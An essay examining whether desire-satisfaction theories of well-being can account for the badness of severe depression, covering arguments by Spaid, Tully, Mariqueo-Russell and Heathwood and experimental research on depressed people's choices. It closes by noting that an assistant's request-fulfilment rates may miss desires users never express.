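*The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* proposes that philosophers should appeal to a case only if there is good evidence that it could occur in a world like ours, which rules out imaginary people who long to eat razor blades. Frankl's prisoners go some way towards meeting this standard because the example is historical. However, Frankl could observe only what they did, and a person can lie still while wanting a great deal. So some defenders of the desire theory reply that the desires are still there but the illness masks or blocks them.

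### A person who wants little and gets it

Spaid's version of the argument doesn't require that depressed people lose all desire. Spaid maintains that people with clinical depression desire almost nothing and get nearly all of what they do desire, so the desire theory appears to imply that they are relatively well off.

Mariqueo-Russell quotes Spaid's hypothetical case of Jane, who knows that she is depressed and that an effective treatment would give her the desires and pleasures most people have. She refuses it because she thinks nothing is worth doing and doesn't care how the treatment would turn out. In the doctoral thesis *A defence of the desire theory of well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell acknowledges that if Jane already has the few things she still wants, desire theories seem to imply that her wellbeing is "at least mildly positive".

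Spaid's real-life example is Leo Tolstoy, who wrote in a memoir that he went on eating and sleeping but had no wish that seemed reasonable to fulfil. If a fairy had offered to grant his desires, he wouldn't have known what to ask for. An assistant that can do almost anything on request would probably have been of little use to him either.

Spaid's claim is too broad as a description of depression in general, since many people with depression have strong desires they can't satisfy. *A defence of the desire theory of well-being* holds that cases like Jane's are uncommon and that most people with severe depression try very hard to get relief. But it concedes that Spaid is probably right about some people, and the argument requires only that some such people exist.

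Mariqueo-Russell instead suggests that Jane may want to be badly off, since she actively refuses treatment and isn't merely indifferent to it. If so, this self-destructive desire leads her to frustrate many of her other desires, and the desire theorist can count her as badly off after all. This could well be true of somebody consumed by guilt or self-contempt, but it is less convincing about Jane. Treatment takes effort, so someone who expects nothing from it has an ordinary reason to decline, and that is the reason Jane gives. Mariqueo-Russell admits that a general desire to be badly off is somewhat contrived, and that narrower self-destructive desires are far more common.

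### Share and balance

An invented example shows what a desire theorist has to say about such people. Nora isn't depressed and has 40 desires, each of strength 5, of which 24 are satisfied. Daniel is depressed and has only 5 desires, each of strength 2, of which 4 are satisfied. Heathwood measures wellbeing by the balance, which is the total strength of a person's satisfied desires minus the total strength of their frustrated ones.

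| Person | Desires | Satisfied | Share satisfied | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 40 of strength 5 | 24 | 60% | 120 − 80 = +40 |
| Daniel | 5 of strength 2 | 4 | 80% | 8 − 2 = +6 |
| Someone with no desires | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Nora with worse luck | 40 of strength 5 | 16 | 40% | 80 − 120 = −40 |

Daniel is better off than Nora if wellbeing is measured by share. He is much worse off than her if it is measured by balance, which is more believable, but his balance is still above zero. The person with no desires has a balance of zero and an undefined share, because the share would be zero divided by zero.

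Daniel's positive balance doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a person has *n* desires of equal strength *s* and satisfies a share *f* of them, then

balance = *n* × *s* × (2*f* − 1)

If more than half of a person's desires are satisfied, the balance is positive, however few or weak those desires are. The kind of depression Spaid describes reduces *n* and *s*, which moves the balance closer to zero but can't make it negative unless *f* also falls.

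A user like Daniel would raise a company's average fulfilment rate, and someone who asked for nothing would not be counted in it. The company could instead count and weight requests, which would be something like measuring the balance. It would then see that Daniel was getting less out of the product than Nora, but not that he was badly off.

### Worse off without being badly off

A desire theorist can reply that depression has deprived Daniel of a great deal, since without it his balance might have been +40, like Nora's. Philosophers often explain the badness of death similarly: being dead isn't painful, but it deprives people of good years they would have had. Mariqueo-Russell applies this idea to depression, which makes people less able to form and satisfy new desires.

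Mariqueo-Russell admits that this explains only why such people are worse off, not why they are badly off, but argues that it may be enough in the rare case of someone without desires. We would hate to change places with that person, but perhaps only because we would lose so much. Someone with no desires also seems better off than someone with many frustrated ones. If we still feel that a person without desires is badly off, Mariqueo-Russell thinks a good theory may override that feeling, since the case is unusual. Desire theorists would then have to accept an unwelcome result, but a "far smaller" one than Tully and Spaid suggest. Mariqueo-Russell is more cautious in *A defence of the desire theory of well-being*, completed a few months after the article, applying the deprivation reply to Tolstoy but finding it unacceptable to say that nothing could benefit or harm Frankl's prisoners, and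 so denying that they had lost every desire.

The deprivation reply also depends on how the person's life would have gone without depression. With worse luck, Nora would satisfy only 16 of her 40 desires, and her balance would be −40. If depression then reduced her desires to a set like Daniel's, her balance would rise to +6, and a desire theorist would have to say that depression had made her better off by 46 points. Depression often follows bereavement, illness or the loss of a job, so it is probably not rare for someone to have many frustrated desires and then few desires of any kind.

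Desire theories also have difficulty explaining why Tolstoy should try to recover. If he is worse off for having so few desires, he would seem to have a self-interested reason to recover and acquire more. But by the same reasoning, everyone has a reason to acquire new desires that are easy to satisfy. The philosopher Dale Dorsey imagines Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests for the job, or take a pill that will make her prefer to remain a pilot. It seems wrong that she should be indifferent between the two. To avoid this result, *A defence of the desire theory of well-being* denies that people have a self-interested reason to acquire desires simply in order to satisfy them. It follows that Tolstoy had no such reason to try to recover, which Mariqueo-Russell calls "somewhat unsettling". This seems a serious problem for a theory of what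 is good for people, because Tolstoy appears to need recovery more than anything else.

### Changing which desires count

Other replies keep the idea that frustrated desires make depression bad, but look for them somewhere other than among the person's present wants.

A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Tully (2018), in *Parsing the Blues*, quotes a mother with postpartum depression who woke one day to find that she didn't care about her baby. Mothers in this position often want very much to care, and that desire is frustrated while the illness lasts. Tully accepts that this accounts for some of the harm, particularly in milder depression. But animals and small children can be depressed too, and they probably have no desires about their desires. Tully argues that an animal reduced by mistreatment to the state of Frankl's prisoners would be badly off, and that second-order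 desires couldn't explain why. A defender could answer that depression is bad for animals and for adults for different reasons, but would then need to explain separately why it is bad for animals. This answer also wouldn't explain why depression is bad for Jane, who has no wish to get her desires back.

Some desire theorists count what a person's fully informed self would want for them. The prisoner's informed self, acting as an adviser, would presumably want him to be freed. Tully asks where the adviser would get this desire. The adviser knows that the war will soon be over and that life afterwards will offer opportunities, but on a view that goes back to David Hume, beliefs and reasoning alone don't make anyone care about anything. Information can correct the desires a person already has, but the prisoner has none to correct. Jane's case supports Tully, because she already knows what treatment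 would do for her, and knowing this doesn't make her want it. Someone might reply that she would want to recover if she pictured recovery vividly enough. But then her good would consist in things she can't at present be brought to want, which weakens the principle that made the theory attractive, that a person's good can't be alien to them.

The prisoner once had desires, such as to be with his family. If past desires count, he is badly off because so many of his are frustrated, and liberation would benefit him by satisfying some of them. Tully replies that discarded desires don't affect wellbeing. As a child he liked bad pop music from the mid-1990s, but hearing it now would do him no good. Never becoming an astronaut doesn't harm someone who once wanted to be one but no longer cares. Otherwise, our abandoned ambitions would harm us all, and Epicurus's advice to give up desires that are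 hard to satisfy would be pointless.

This answer may be too quick, because growing out of a desire is different from losing it to an illness. Solomon lost his desire to publish a novel because he became depressed before it came out, not because he decided the ambition was childish. A desire theorist could count the desires people lose through illness and ignore those they outgrow. But they would then have to say which ways of losing a desire are unhealthy, and that seems hard to do by looking only at what people want.

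### Accepting the result or finding another source of ill-being

A desire theorist could accept that Frankl's prisoners were neither well off nor badly off once they had stopped wanting anything. The theorist could still say that the Nazis had done the prisoners a monstrous wrong and that the prisoners had suffered terribly before they reached that state. Tully admits that he has no decisive argument against this response, but he finds it unbelievable that freeing the prisoners would not have benefited them. He adds that many philosophers who accept a theory of wellbeing also think that only effects on wellbeing make actions right or wrong. Together with that view, the response implies that beating the prisoners was not wrong. A desire theorist who believes in rights can avoid this conclusion, but still has to say that the beating did not harm the prisoners.

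A desire theorist could also use desire to explain only what is good for people, and explain what is bad for them by something else, such as pain. Tully objects that wellbeing and ill-being are opposites, so we should expect their sources to be opposites too. Otherwise, it seems that someone could be very well off and very badly off overall at the same time. This objection isn't very persuasive, because a theorist can subtract the pain from the satisfied desires to get a single total, much as a firm subtracts its costs from its sales even though they have different causes. Tully's better objection is that even if something other than desire makes the prisoners' lives bad, the theory still implies that nothing can be good for them in itself as long as they want nothing.

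Heathwood calls the usual position the Frustration View. It holds that if satisfied desires are the basic good, then frustrated desires are the only corresponding basic bad. More recently, Heathwood and others have suggested that ill-being instead consists in getting what one is averse to. Wanting a delicious meal and dreading a missed flight are different states, and on this view missing the flight is bad because one was averse to it. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* defends a related division, in which attraction accounts for the good side of wellbeing and aversion for the bad side.

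This helps with a large part of depression. Daniel may want very little but be strongly averse to how he feels. If his four satisfied desires are worth +8, and he spends the day in dread, to which he is averse with strength 20, his total is −12. On this theory he is badly off, even though he gets 80% of what he wants. It doesn't help with Frankl's prisoners, who seemed as indifferent to punishment as to everything else. If they had lost their aversions too, their total would again be zero.

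Fanciullo argues in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* that the aversion theory also fails to explain why bad feelings are bad. Suppose someone is disappointed because the pizza they wanted isn't coming. The theory implies that this disappointment is bad for them only if they are averse to it. But getting what one is averse to produces anxiety, so they should feel anxious as well as disappointed, and people usually don't. If they did, the anxiety would be bad only because of a further aversion, which would produce more anxiety, and so on. It is simpler to say that disappointment is bad because of how it feels. Fanciullo notes that hedonists have an advantage here, though he doesn't conclude that feelings are all that matters.

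### Pleasure, objective goods and mixtures of the two

Hedonists can easily explain why most depression is bad, because it feels bad. If Jane's days feel bleak, she is badly off whatever she wants. But some people with severe depression feel very little. Tully cites a woman who describes having "no emotions on anything", neither happy nor sad. He also cites research by Jonathan Rottenberg and colleagues in which depressed people reacted less than others to both good and bad events. A hedonist has to assign zero wellbeing to a person who feels nothing, just as a desire theorist does to a person who wants nothing. Fanciullo's baseline for comparing feelings is a life spent staring at a wall without emotion. For a hedonist, the most emotionally numb cases of depression would be close to this life, and so better than a day of mild anxiety.

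A hedonist might answer that the numb person is missing the pleasure of being absorbed in something. Tully replies that missing a pleasure only makes a life less good than it could be. He has never tasted a durian, for example, and this doesn't make his life bad. So the difference between being worse off and being badly off is a problem for hedonists as well as for the deprivation reply.

How much this counts against either theory depends on how many people are really in such a state. Yu (2025), in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire*, argues that the problem for desire theories arises only in depression without any feelings, and that recognizing this weakens the objection. That is plausible, because few of us can clearly imagine being awake and feeling nothing. We may be convinced that Frankl's prisoners were badly off partly because we imagine them still feeling hunger and misery.

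Tully thinks depression is bad because it destroys or suppresses what people care about. He follows the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that caring about something means being emotionally vulnerable to how it fares. A person whose emotions have gone flat can't care in this sense, and Tully thinks they lose part of themselves, because our cares make us who we are. They also become less able to act, since no option looks better than any other, and their life stops having meaning for them. He concludes that ill-being is partly independent of the mind. But caring is a state of mind, and the meaning he thinks depressed people lose is, by his own account, subjective. His argument may show that a life can be bad without pain or frustrated desires, but it doesn't show that anything outside the mind makes it bad.

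Objective theories allow things outside the mind to count towards wellbeing. Tully suggests that they could account better for Frankl's prisoners, who lacked most or all of the things that make a life good and had many of the things that make it bad. An objective theorist can say this without asking what the prisoners wanted. But the theorist's list has to include bad things as well as goods, since a shortage of goods might only make a life less good. The choice of goods also matters. When Solomon was depressed, he had a well-reviewed novel and more friends than he could face calling back, so he would score highly on a list of achievement and friendship. To count him as badly off, the theorist has to include a state of mind, such as enjoyment or engagement with one's life, and treat its absence as a serious harm.

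The usual objection to objective theories is alienation: they imply that friendship could be part of someone's good even if it left them completely cold. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* considers the reply that we often call things good for people whether they like them or not. Medicine is an example, but taking it is good only as a means to health, which the patient usually does want. This defence of desire theories is harder to apply to depression, because the patient may not want to be well either. In such a case, the patient's alienation from their own good looks more like part of the illness than a defect in the objective theory.

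Hybrid theorists try to combine the two approaches. In one version, something benefits a person only if it is a real good, such as health or friendship, and the person desires that kind of good. The desire can be general, so someone who wants aesthetic experience benefits from hearing a beautiful song even if they had never heard of it. This rules out worthless objects of desire and avoids alienation, but it awkwardly implies that health is no part of a person's wellbeing if they don't want it. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* argues that hybrid theorists can answer this objection in a way that should satisfy most people who think some things are good for us whether or not we want them. However, the theory still implies that nothing can be good in itself for a person with no desires at all, which is what Tully found absurd about the desire theory. A hybrid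 theorist could drop the requirement of desire on the bad side and say that illness and isolation harm people whether they mind or not. Jane could then be badly off, but until she began to want things again, recovering her health would benefit her only by removing a harm.

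## Whether depression removes desires or blocks them

The argument against desire theories depends on the premise that severe depression can remove desires without frustrating them. Watching someone isn't enough to confirm this. Suppose a woman used to phone her sister every Sunday and hasn't phoned for two months. She may no longer want to talk to her sister. She may still want to without knowing it, because the illness keeps the desire from affecting what she does or feels. Or she may lie awake wanting to phone but be unable to do it. In the last two cases her desire is unsatisfied, and a desire theorist can say that this is why her life is going badly.

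### Desires that don't show

Many philosophers think of desires as dispositions to act or feel in certain ways, and a disposition can exist without showing. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops the box. Similarly, someone who wants new skates still wants them while thinking about something else. According to the masking reply, Frankl's prisoners were still disposed to be glad of freedom and to do what they could to get it, but depression kept these dispositions from having any effect.

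Recovery offers some evidence that depression blocks desires rather than removing them. Most of people's old desires come back much as they were, which would be a strange coincidence if the illness had destroyed them and people had rebuilt each one. Tully answers that many desires don't come back, and that recovery is often slow and uneven enough for people to have rebuilt the ones that do. This answer is less convincing when recovery is fast. *Anti-Anhedonic Effect of Ketamine and Its Neural Correlates in Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* (Lally et al., 2014) reports that 36 patients' anhedonia scores fell within 40 minutes of a single ketamine infusion. The scores measured what patients would enjoy, not what they wanted, so they are only indirect evidence about desire. Still, 40 minutes seems too short a time to rebuild lost desires.

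Tully thinks we can tell a lost disposition from a masked one by looking at what underlies it. If a vase survives a fall and its microscopic structure turns out to have changed, it has probably stopped being fragile. Similarly, someone whose apathy comes from brain damage may really have lost their desires. Tully could limit his argument to such people, and it would still work against a theory that has to hold without exception.

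Tully's main objection to the masking reply is that satisfying a masked desire doesn't seem to benefit anyone. He imagines being mildly depressed and losing his taste for lasagne, his favourite food. Suppose he still has the desire but it is masked, so he isn't aware of it and it doesn't influence what he does. A friend who doesn't know this makes lasagne to cheer him up. He can taste it but gets no pleasure from it. If satisfying masked desires were good for people, this dinner would be better for him than equally nutritious pasta he had never cared about, and it would be slightly bad for him if the friend had to work late and couldn't cook. Neither seems true to Tully, though he allows that other people's intuitions may differ.

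Mariqueo-Russell replies that Tully may want to enjoy lasagne, not just to have it in front of him. In that case the dinner doesn't satisfy his desire, because depression has taken away the pleasure that was part of what he wanted. This is plausible for food. It also gives the desire theorist another way to explain how depression frustrates desires, since someone with consummatory anhedonia can get the meal, the concert and the holiday and still not get what they wanted from any of them. But the reply makes it harder to explain how freeing one of Frankl's prisoners would have benefited him straight away. If he wanted to enjoy being at home, his desire wouldn't have been satisfied until he could enjoy things again.

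Lasagne may also be a poor test, because people mostly want it for the pleasure of eating it, and many desires aren't for pleasure. A depressed father might be too numb to feel anything when his daughter recovers from a serious illness. It's easier to believe that her recovery is good for him, and that her death would have been bad for him, even if he could feel neither joy nor grief. This intuition may really be about what is good or bad for the daughter, but the case at least shows that Tully can't generalise from lasagne to everything a depressed person might still want.

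Yu defends the masking reply even for people whose depression has left them without any feelings. Yu argues that they plausibly still have desires, in the sense of dispositions to act or feel, and that it is bad for them when these masked desires are frustrated. This would let a desire theorist count Frankl's prisoners as badly off. However, it weakens one of the theory's attractions, the idea that a person's good has to engage them, because a desire doesn't engage anyone while it is masked. The theorist has to say it is enough that the desire belongs to the person and would move them if they were well.

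### Desires that people feel but can't act on

Masking is a hypothesis about desires that people can't detect in themselves. Many people with depression instead describe knowing very well what they want and being unable to do it. Mariqueo-Russell takes an example from Swartzer's *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (2015). A man knew that his son's wedding would be emotional and that strong emotions, good or bad, made him worse. He had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy, but he had it anyway to be ready for the wedding. It didn't help, and he said it "broke my heart" that he couldn't get out of bed on the day.

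This man seems to have wanted to go to the wedding, since he had agreed to a treatment he dreaded so that he could go, and missing it hurt him. Mariqueo-Russell concludes that depression had weakened his motivation but not his desire. On this view, severe depression frustrates many desires because the person can no longer do what would satisfy them, so a desire theory can explain why it is bad in the same way it explains other harms.

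The philosopher Brendan de Kenessey, who has been hospitalised for depression, makes a similar point in *Depression and the Good* (Blog of the APA, 2023). De Kenessey finds it baffling that philosophers have described severely depressed people as wanting nothing. While lying paralysed in bed, de Kenessey "desperately wanted to get up", but felt as unable to as someone handcuffed to the bedposts. On a school trip to the Grand Canyon during an earlier episode, the view looked as flat to de Kenessey as a painted backdrop in an old film. So the same person could lose the ability to appreciate things and still want other things badly.

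De Kenessey connects this with a theory of the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, who thinks mood evolved to match effort to opportunity, rising when effort is likely to succeed and falling to save energy when it isn't. Nesse suggests that depression is an extreme form of this drop in mood, caused by believing that one's goals are out of reach. He has observed that many of his patients were pursuing goals they could never achieve. De Kenessey had wanted to be a great philosopher, like Kant or Plato, and began to recover only after giving up that goal.

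A desire theorist can easily explain that recovery. A frustrated desire of strength 10 subtracts 10 from a person's total, and giving up the desire ends the loss. But the theory of mood could also support Tully, who points out that in several theories of this kind, the function of depression is to force an animal to abandon a goal. If depression succeeds, the desire eventually disappears. Nesse's account also doesn't fit everyone, since some depressed people readily give up unreachable goals but then have trouble finding new ones.

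Testimony like de Kenessey's shows that blocked desires exist, but it is weaker evidence about how common they are. People who write about their depression have usually recovered enough to write, and someone who wanted nothing for three months may have little to say about it. Solomon's testimony that he felt only "nullity" when his novel came out suggests that desires can also disappear. Depression probably blocks some desires and removes others, perhaps in the same person in the same week. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this, and holds that depression does its harm by frustrating the desires that remain and that losing the others is harmless.

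### Giving up the link between strength and motivation

To say that the father strongly wanted to go to the wedding and was hardly moved to go, Mariqueo-Russell has to reject what the article calls proportionalism. This is the view that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. A simple model shows what changes. Suppose a person acts on a desire when

*k* × *s* > *c*

where *s* is the strength of the desire, *k* is how much motivation each unit of strength produces, and *c* is how hard the action feels. Proportionalism says that *k* is the same for every desire a person has, at all times. Let the father's desire to attend have a strength of 10, and let getting there have a cost of 4. When he is well, *k* is 1, so he goes. If depression lowers *k* to 0.3, his motivation is only 3, and he stays in bed. His desire still has a strength of 10, so missing the wedding is as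 bad for him as it would have been before he was ill.

He would also stay in bed if *k* were still 1 and the desire itself had shrunk to 3. Missing the wedding would then be a much smaller loss to him. His behaviour is the same in both cases, and only what he says and feels about it suggests which is true.

Cases unrelated to depression also give reasons to give up proportionalism. Someone who forgets to pay off a credit card hasn't stopped wanting to avoid the charge. Road rage can produce a powerful urge to shout at a stranger, although the desire behind it is trivial and disappears within a minute. People who give in to temptation often feel at the time that they are acting against what they want most. Mariqueo-Russell admits that each case might have another explanation, but thinks that together they make proportionalism unattractive.

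If desires are dispositions to feel pleasure at the thought of something, or a kind of belief about what is worth doing, there is little reason to expect a desire's strength to match how much it motivates someone. Rejecting that match is a problem mainly for people who define desires by their effects on action. If wanting something just means being motivated to get it, then the father didn't want to go. Mariqueo-Russell thinks this definition is plainly wrong, because people want things they have no idea how to get, and a football fan can want a team to win without being able to do anything about it.

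Swartzer raises a related problem for philosophers who use depression to argue that moral beliefs can't motivate anyone by themselves. Alfred Mele imagines a woman, Eve, who has lost her husband and children. She still believes she ought to look after her sick uncle, but has no motivation to do it. Some philosophers infer that motivation must come from a separate desire, which Eve has lost. But depressed people sometimes lack the motivation to pursue their desires too. If beliefs can't be a source of motivation because depression can leave them in place without effect, then neither can desires. The reasonable response is to accept that a state can normally motivate people and still fail to when they are ill.

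Heathwood distinguishes behavioural desire from genuine attraction, which gives another way to describe the father. He was genuinely attracted to the wedding but lacked the disposition to get up and go. Mariqueo-Russell doubts that these are two kinds of desire, because a single desire can lose its enthusiasm and regain it, and because both enthusiasm and motivation come in degrees. Even if there are two kinds, people with mild anhedonia may pursue things without enthusiasm, and it would be strange if getting those things could never be good for them. This seems a fair objection to counting only desires that come with enthusiasm. Both descriptions of the father, though, allow him to want the wedding very much and still stay in bed.

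### Explaining the harm by aversion

Another reply is that depressed people are badly off because they are getting what they are averse to, however little they want. Unlike the earlier replies, this one doesn't depend on hidden or helpless desires. Heathwood's *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists* (2022) gives the most careful argument for this account of ill-being, but doesn't discuss depression.

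Heathwood starts by defending the ordinary view. If the day is cloudy, it seems worse to want sunshine than not to care, so frustrated desires look bad. But people who want sunshine usually also dislike the cloud, and the dislike could be what is bad for them. To separate the two, he imagines an animal with a very simple mind that can be averse to a taste but can't think about anything that isn't happening. It therefore can't want the taste to be absent, so it has no frustrated desire. The experience is still bad for it, so frustrated desires can't be the only thing that is bad for anyone.

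Frustrated desires and satisfied aversions (getting what one is averse to) might both be bad. Heathwood considers a train passenger who hears a rumour that the company is giving away free beer. She would love one, but isn't at all disappointed when the rumour turns out to be false. Her desire is frustrated, but she is averse to nothing. At first it seems slightly worse to be her than to be someone with no interest in beer. Heathwood compares this with his dislike of feeling a shirt tag on his neck. When he can't feel the tag, his dislike doesn't make him better off than someone who wouldn't mind it. If escaping what one is averse to isn't good in itself, then missing what one wants may not be bad in itself. He tentatively concludes that, of the two, only satisfied aversions are bad.

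Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, reaches the same conclusion from a principle. Desire theorists think that something can be good for people only if they have a positive attitude to it, so they should also think that something can be bad for people only if they have a negative attitude to it. Kelley's example is Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but lacks the ability. If he is entirely at peace with this, it is a pity that he will miss something good, but it is hard to see how that makes his life bad.

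Attraction and aversion can also differ greatly in strength when they concern the same thing. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* gives the example of being covered in ants, which most people would hate, though they get no satisfaction from walking to work without any on them. Someone with depression could likewise hate how they feel without being drawn to any particular alternative, and so have very little to ask for. This seems to describe many people who are miserable and have no plans.

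Appealing to people's aversions doesn't help with those who have none. Tiberius and DeYoung (2022), in *Pain, Depression, and Goal-Fulfillment Theories of Ill-Being*, argue that aversions can explain why pain and nausea are bad on theories that base wellbeing on people's goals. They treat a person too depressed to have any goals or desires as a separate problem, which suggests that aversions alone don't solve it.

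The aversion account also conflicts with the masking reply. Suppose a numb person has a masked desire to see his family, but being apart from them doesn't bother him. Yu's view implies that the separation is bad for him because it frustrates the desire, while Kelley's principle implies that it isn't, because he has no negative attitude to it. A desire theorist could say that he has masked aversions too, but the principle was appealing because it seemed wrong to call something bad for a person who isn't bothered by it. The father who missed the wedding is badly off on either view, since he wanted to be there and hated not being there. The theorist still has to choose which reply to give about Frankl's prisoners, who remain the difficult case.

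### Laboratory evidence on wanting and enjoying

Psychologists have tried to measure wanting separately from enjoying, often by offering people a choice between an easy task for a small reward and a hard task for a larger one. In the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, developed by Treadway, Zald and others, the easy task is to press a button 30 times in seven seconds with the index finger, for a chance of winning $1. The hard task is to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the weaker hand, for a chance of winning up to $4.30. Before choosing, participants learn how much the hard task pays and their chance of winning, which is 12%, 50% or 88%.

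Treadway, Bossaller and colleagues (2012), in *Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder*, gave the task to 20 patients and 15 healthy volunteers. The patients chose the hard option less often. They also adjusted their choices less to the size and likelihood of the reward, so they sometimes passed up the hard task even when the expected reward was high. The groups were too small to estimate the difference reliably.

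Sherdell, Waugh and Gotlib (2012), in *Anticipatory Pleasure Predicts Motivation for Reward in Major Depression*, separated enjoyment from effort more directly. They asked 38 depressed people and 30 people who had never had a psychiatric disorder to rate how much they liked a set of cartoons, some funny and some not. Participants then chose which kind to see next, knowing how much work each choice required. The depressed group liked the cartoons as much as the others did. Among the healthy participants, those who liked the funny cartoons more were willing to work harder for them. Among the depressed participants, effort was predicted by how much pleasure they generally expected from things, not by how much they liked the cartoons.

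This looks like motivational anhedonia without the consummatory kind, but a cartoon is a small pleasure, and other studies have found that depressed people also enjoy things less. *A Meta-Analysis of Emotional Reactivity in Major Depressive Disorder* (Bylsma, Morris and Rottenberg, 2008) combined 19 laboratory studies and found that depressed participants reacted less than others to positive material, by about half a standard deviation, and less to negative material, by about a quarter. *Anticipatory and Consummatory Pleasure and Displeasure in Major Depressive Disorder* (Wu, Mata and colleagues, 2017) followed 41 depressed and 39 healthy adults through a week of ordinary life, prompting them eight times a day. The depressed group looked forward to activities less and enjoyed them less. They also expected and felt more displeasure, as the aversion account requires.

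On average, depressed people's choices don't differ much from healthy people's. *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers* (Halahakoon et al., 2020) combined 48 studies with 1,767 depressed participants and 1,387 healthy ones. On tasks that required weighing up rewards, the depressed participants did 0.31 standard deviations worse on average. With a gap that size, almost four in ten of them would do better than the average healthy volunteer. The two groups differed little or not at all in how vigorously they responded for a reward. These results fit badly with the idea that depression generally leaves people wanting almost nothing. They don't refute Tully, because someone who has stopped getting out of bed is unlikely to take part in an experiment.

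A person might choose the easy task because they want the money less, don't expect to win, or find it harder to press the button. Vinckier and colleagues (2022), in *Elevated Effort Cost Identified by Computational Modeling*, tried to tell such explanations apart. They gave 35 depressed patients and 35 healthy volunteers a series of tasks involving ratings, choices, physical and mental effort, and learning, and fitted mathematical models to the results. Effort deterred the patients much more than the volunteers, while the patients' sensitivity to rewards and punishments was relatively normal. In the model of the father and the wedding, this corresponds to a rise in *c* with little change in *s*. This is the best laboratory evidence here for blocked desires, but the group was fairly small. The experimenters also chose the rewards, and a person's desire to win a few euros may be a poor measure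 of how much they want to see their children.

### Unmet desires that never become requests

Daniel, the depressed man in the earlier example, had five desires of strength 2. Four were satisfied, which gave him a balance of +6. Suppose that before he became ill he also wanted to go back to work and to see more of his daughter, each with a strength of 5, and that neither is happening. Suppose also that he asks an assistant for help with each of the five weaker desires and never mentions the two stronger ones.

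| What depression did to the two larger desires | Requests fulfilled | Balance of desires | Would he name them if asked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed them | 80% | 8 − 2 = +6 | No |
| Masked them | 80% | 8 − 12 = −4 | No |
| Left him wanting both but unable to act | 80% | 8 − 12 = −4 | Probably |

Two blocked desires are enough to make him badly off by the desire theorist's own calculation, but the fulfilment rate stays at 80% because it counts only what he asks for. A man who thinks he will never work again has little reason to ask for help with a job application.

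The last column separates desires that a company could learn about from those it couldn't. If Daniel knows what he wants but can't pursue it, he might say so when asked directly, even though his requests would never reveal it. He wouldn't mention a masked desire, because he isn't aware of it. On the aversion account, the company would have to ask what he dislikes about his life, which he might find easier to say than what he wants.

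People make some requests only because a stronger desire has been blocked. The father who couldn't get to the wedding might have asked an assistant to write an apology to his son. If the apology was good, he might have been grateful and given it a thumbs-up. The log would show a fulfilled request with a good rating, but not how much he had wanted to be at the wedding.

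## What people with depression choose and ask for

A log of requests contains only the wants a user chooses to express. It is a fair sample of what would be good for them only if the things they leave out aren't systematically more valuable than the things they ask for. This may not hold in depression, because people with a low opinion of themselves may not think their larger problems are worth anyone's trouble. Depression may even affect what people choose when every option is equally easy to get, a possibility psychologists have tested in a series of experiments.

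### Sad pictures and sad music

Depressed people sometimes choose things that make them sad, as Millgram, Joormann and Tamir found in *Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (2015). They showed 30 photographs, ten of them sad, to 61 female students, about half of whom had clinical depression. After each photograph, the student pressed one key to see it again or another to see a black screen. The depressed students chose to see an average of 5.4 of the sad photographs again, and the others 3.6. Both groups chose to see nearly all the happy ones again. In a second experiment, 65 students heard extracts from six pieces of music and picked one to hear in full. Of the depressed students, 62% picked a sad piece, compared with 24% of the others.

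To test whether depressed people try to cheer themselves up but do it badly, the researchers taught another 61 students to strengthen or weaken their reaction to a picture by reinterpreting it, then let them choose which to do. The depressed students were about as good at this as the others. But with sad pictures, they chose to strengthen their reaction 58% of the time, compared with 33% for the others, and the more often they did so, the sadder they became.

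The depressed students in the first experiment still wanted happiness far more than sadness, though by a slightly smaller margin than the other students. When asked how much they generally wanted to feel sad, on a scale from 1 to 7, the depressed group averaged 2.1 and the others 1.4. For happiness, the averages were 6.4 and 6.8.

Yoon, Verona and colleagues (2019) repeated the music experiment with 38 depressed and 38 healthy students in *Why Do Depressed People Prefer Sad Music?* and found an even larger difference. They also asked the students to explain their choices. Of the 21 depressed students who had picked sad music, 13 called it relaxing, calming or soothing, and only three mentioned anything like sadness or darkness. These 21 students also reported feeling happier and less sad while listening to their chosen piece than at the start of the session. If their reports are right, they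 chose well, and an assistant that played them sad music on request would do them some good.

A wish for calm only partly explains the preference for sad music. In a second task, Yoon and colleagues had the students choose between pairs of clips that differed in both emotion and energy. The depressed students were more drawn than the others to slow, sad music but no more drawn to energetic sad music, which fits the explanation. However, they showed no special liking for calm, happy music.

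Arens and Stangier thought that a group of female students aged about 20 might not represent depressed people in general, so for *Sad as a Matter of Evidence* (2020) they tested 50 outpatients with depression, whose average age was 41, and 50 people without it. The depressed group again chose sad music more often, by 51% to 32%. Patients who chose it tended to say it made them feel like themselves, while the others who chose it tended to say it made them feel good. The researchers take this as support for self-verification theory, which holds that people seek out experiences that confirm their view of themselves, even an unflattering one. However, this comparison of reasons involved a few dozen people at most. The patients also agreed about as strongly that sadness in general could feel calming or good as that it confirmed who they were.

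No earlier study had offered participants music that was simply calm. In *Desired Sadness, Happiness, Fear and Calmness in Depression*, Mizrahi Lakan, Millgram and Tamir offered it to 36 students with depression and 36 without. The students chose between two clips of different kinds at a time. The figures show how often they chose each kind when it was one of the two.

| Kind of clip | Depressed students | Other students |
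|---|---|---|
| Calm | 72% | 65% |
| Sad | 51% | 38% |
| Happy | 42% | 63% |
| Fearful | 35% | 33% |

The researchers had registered a prediction that depressed students would choose sad music over every other kind, but both the depressed and the non-depressed students liked calm music best. The depressed students still chose more sad music than the others. The researchers doubt that a desire for calm fully explains this, partly because people may not know why they choose what they choose.

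It is also unclear whether choosing sad music improves anyone's mood for long. Yoon (2020), in *Depression, Music Choice, and Affective Outcomes in Daily Life*, followed 77 people for three days as they picked songs from a library and rated their feelings before and after. People with and without depression both felt more relaxed after a sad song, but also less happy. So a depressed user who asks for a sad playlist might be soothing themselves, prolonging a low mood, or both, and the assistant can fulfil the request perfectly in each case.

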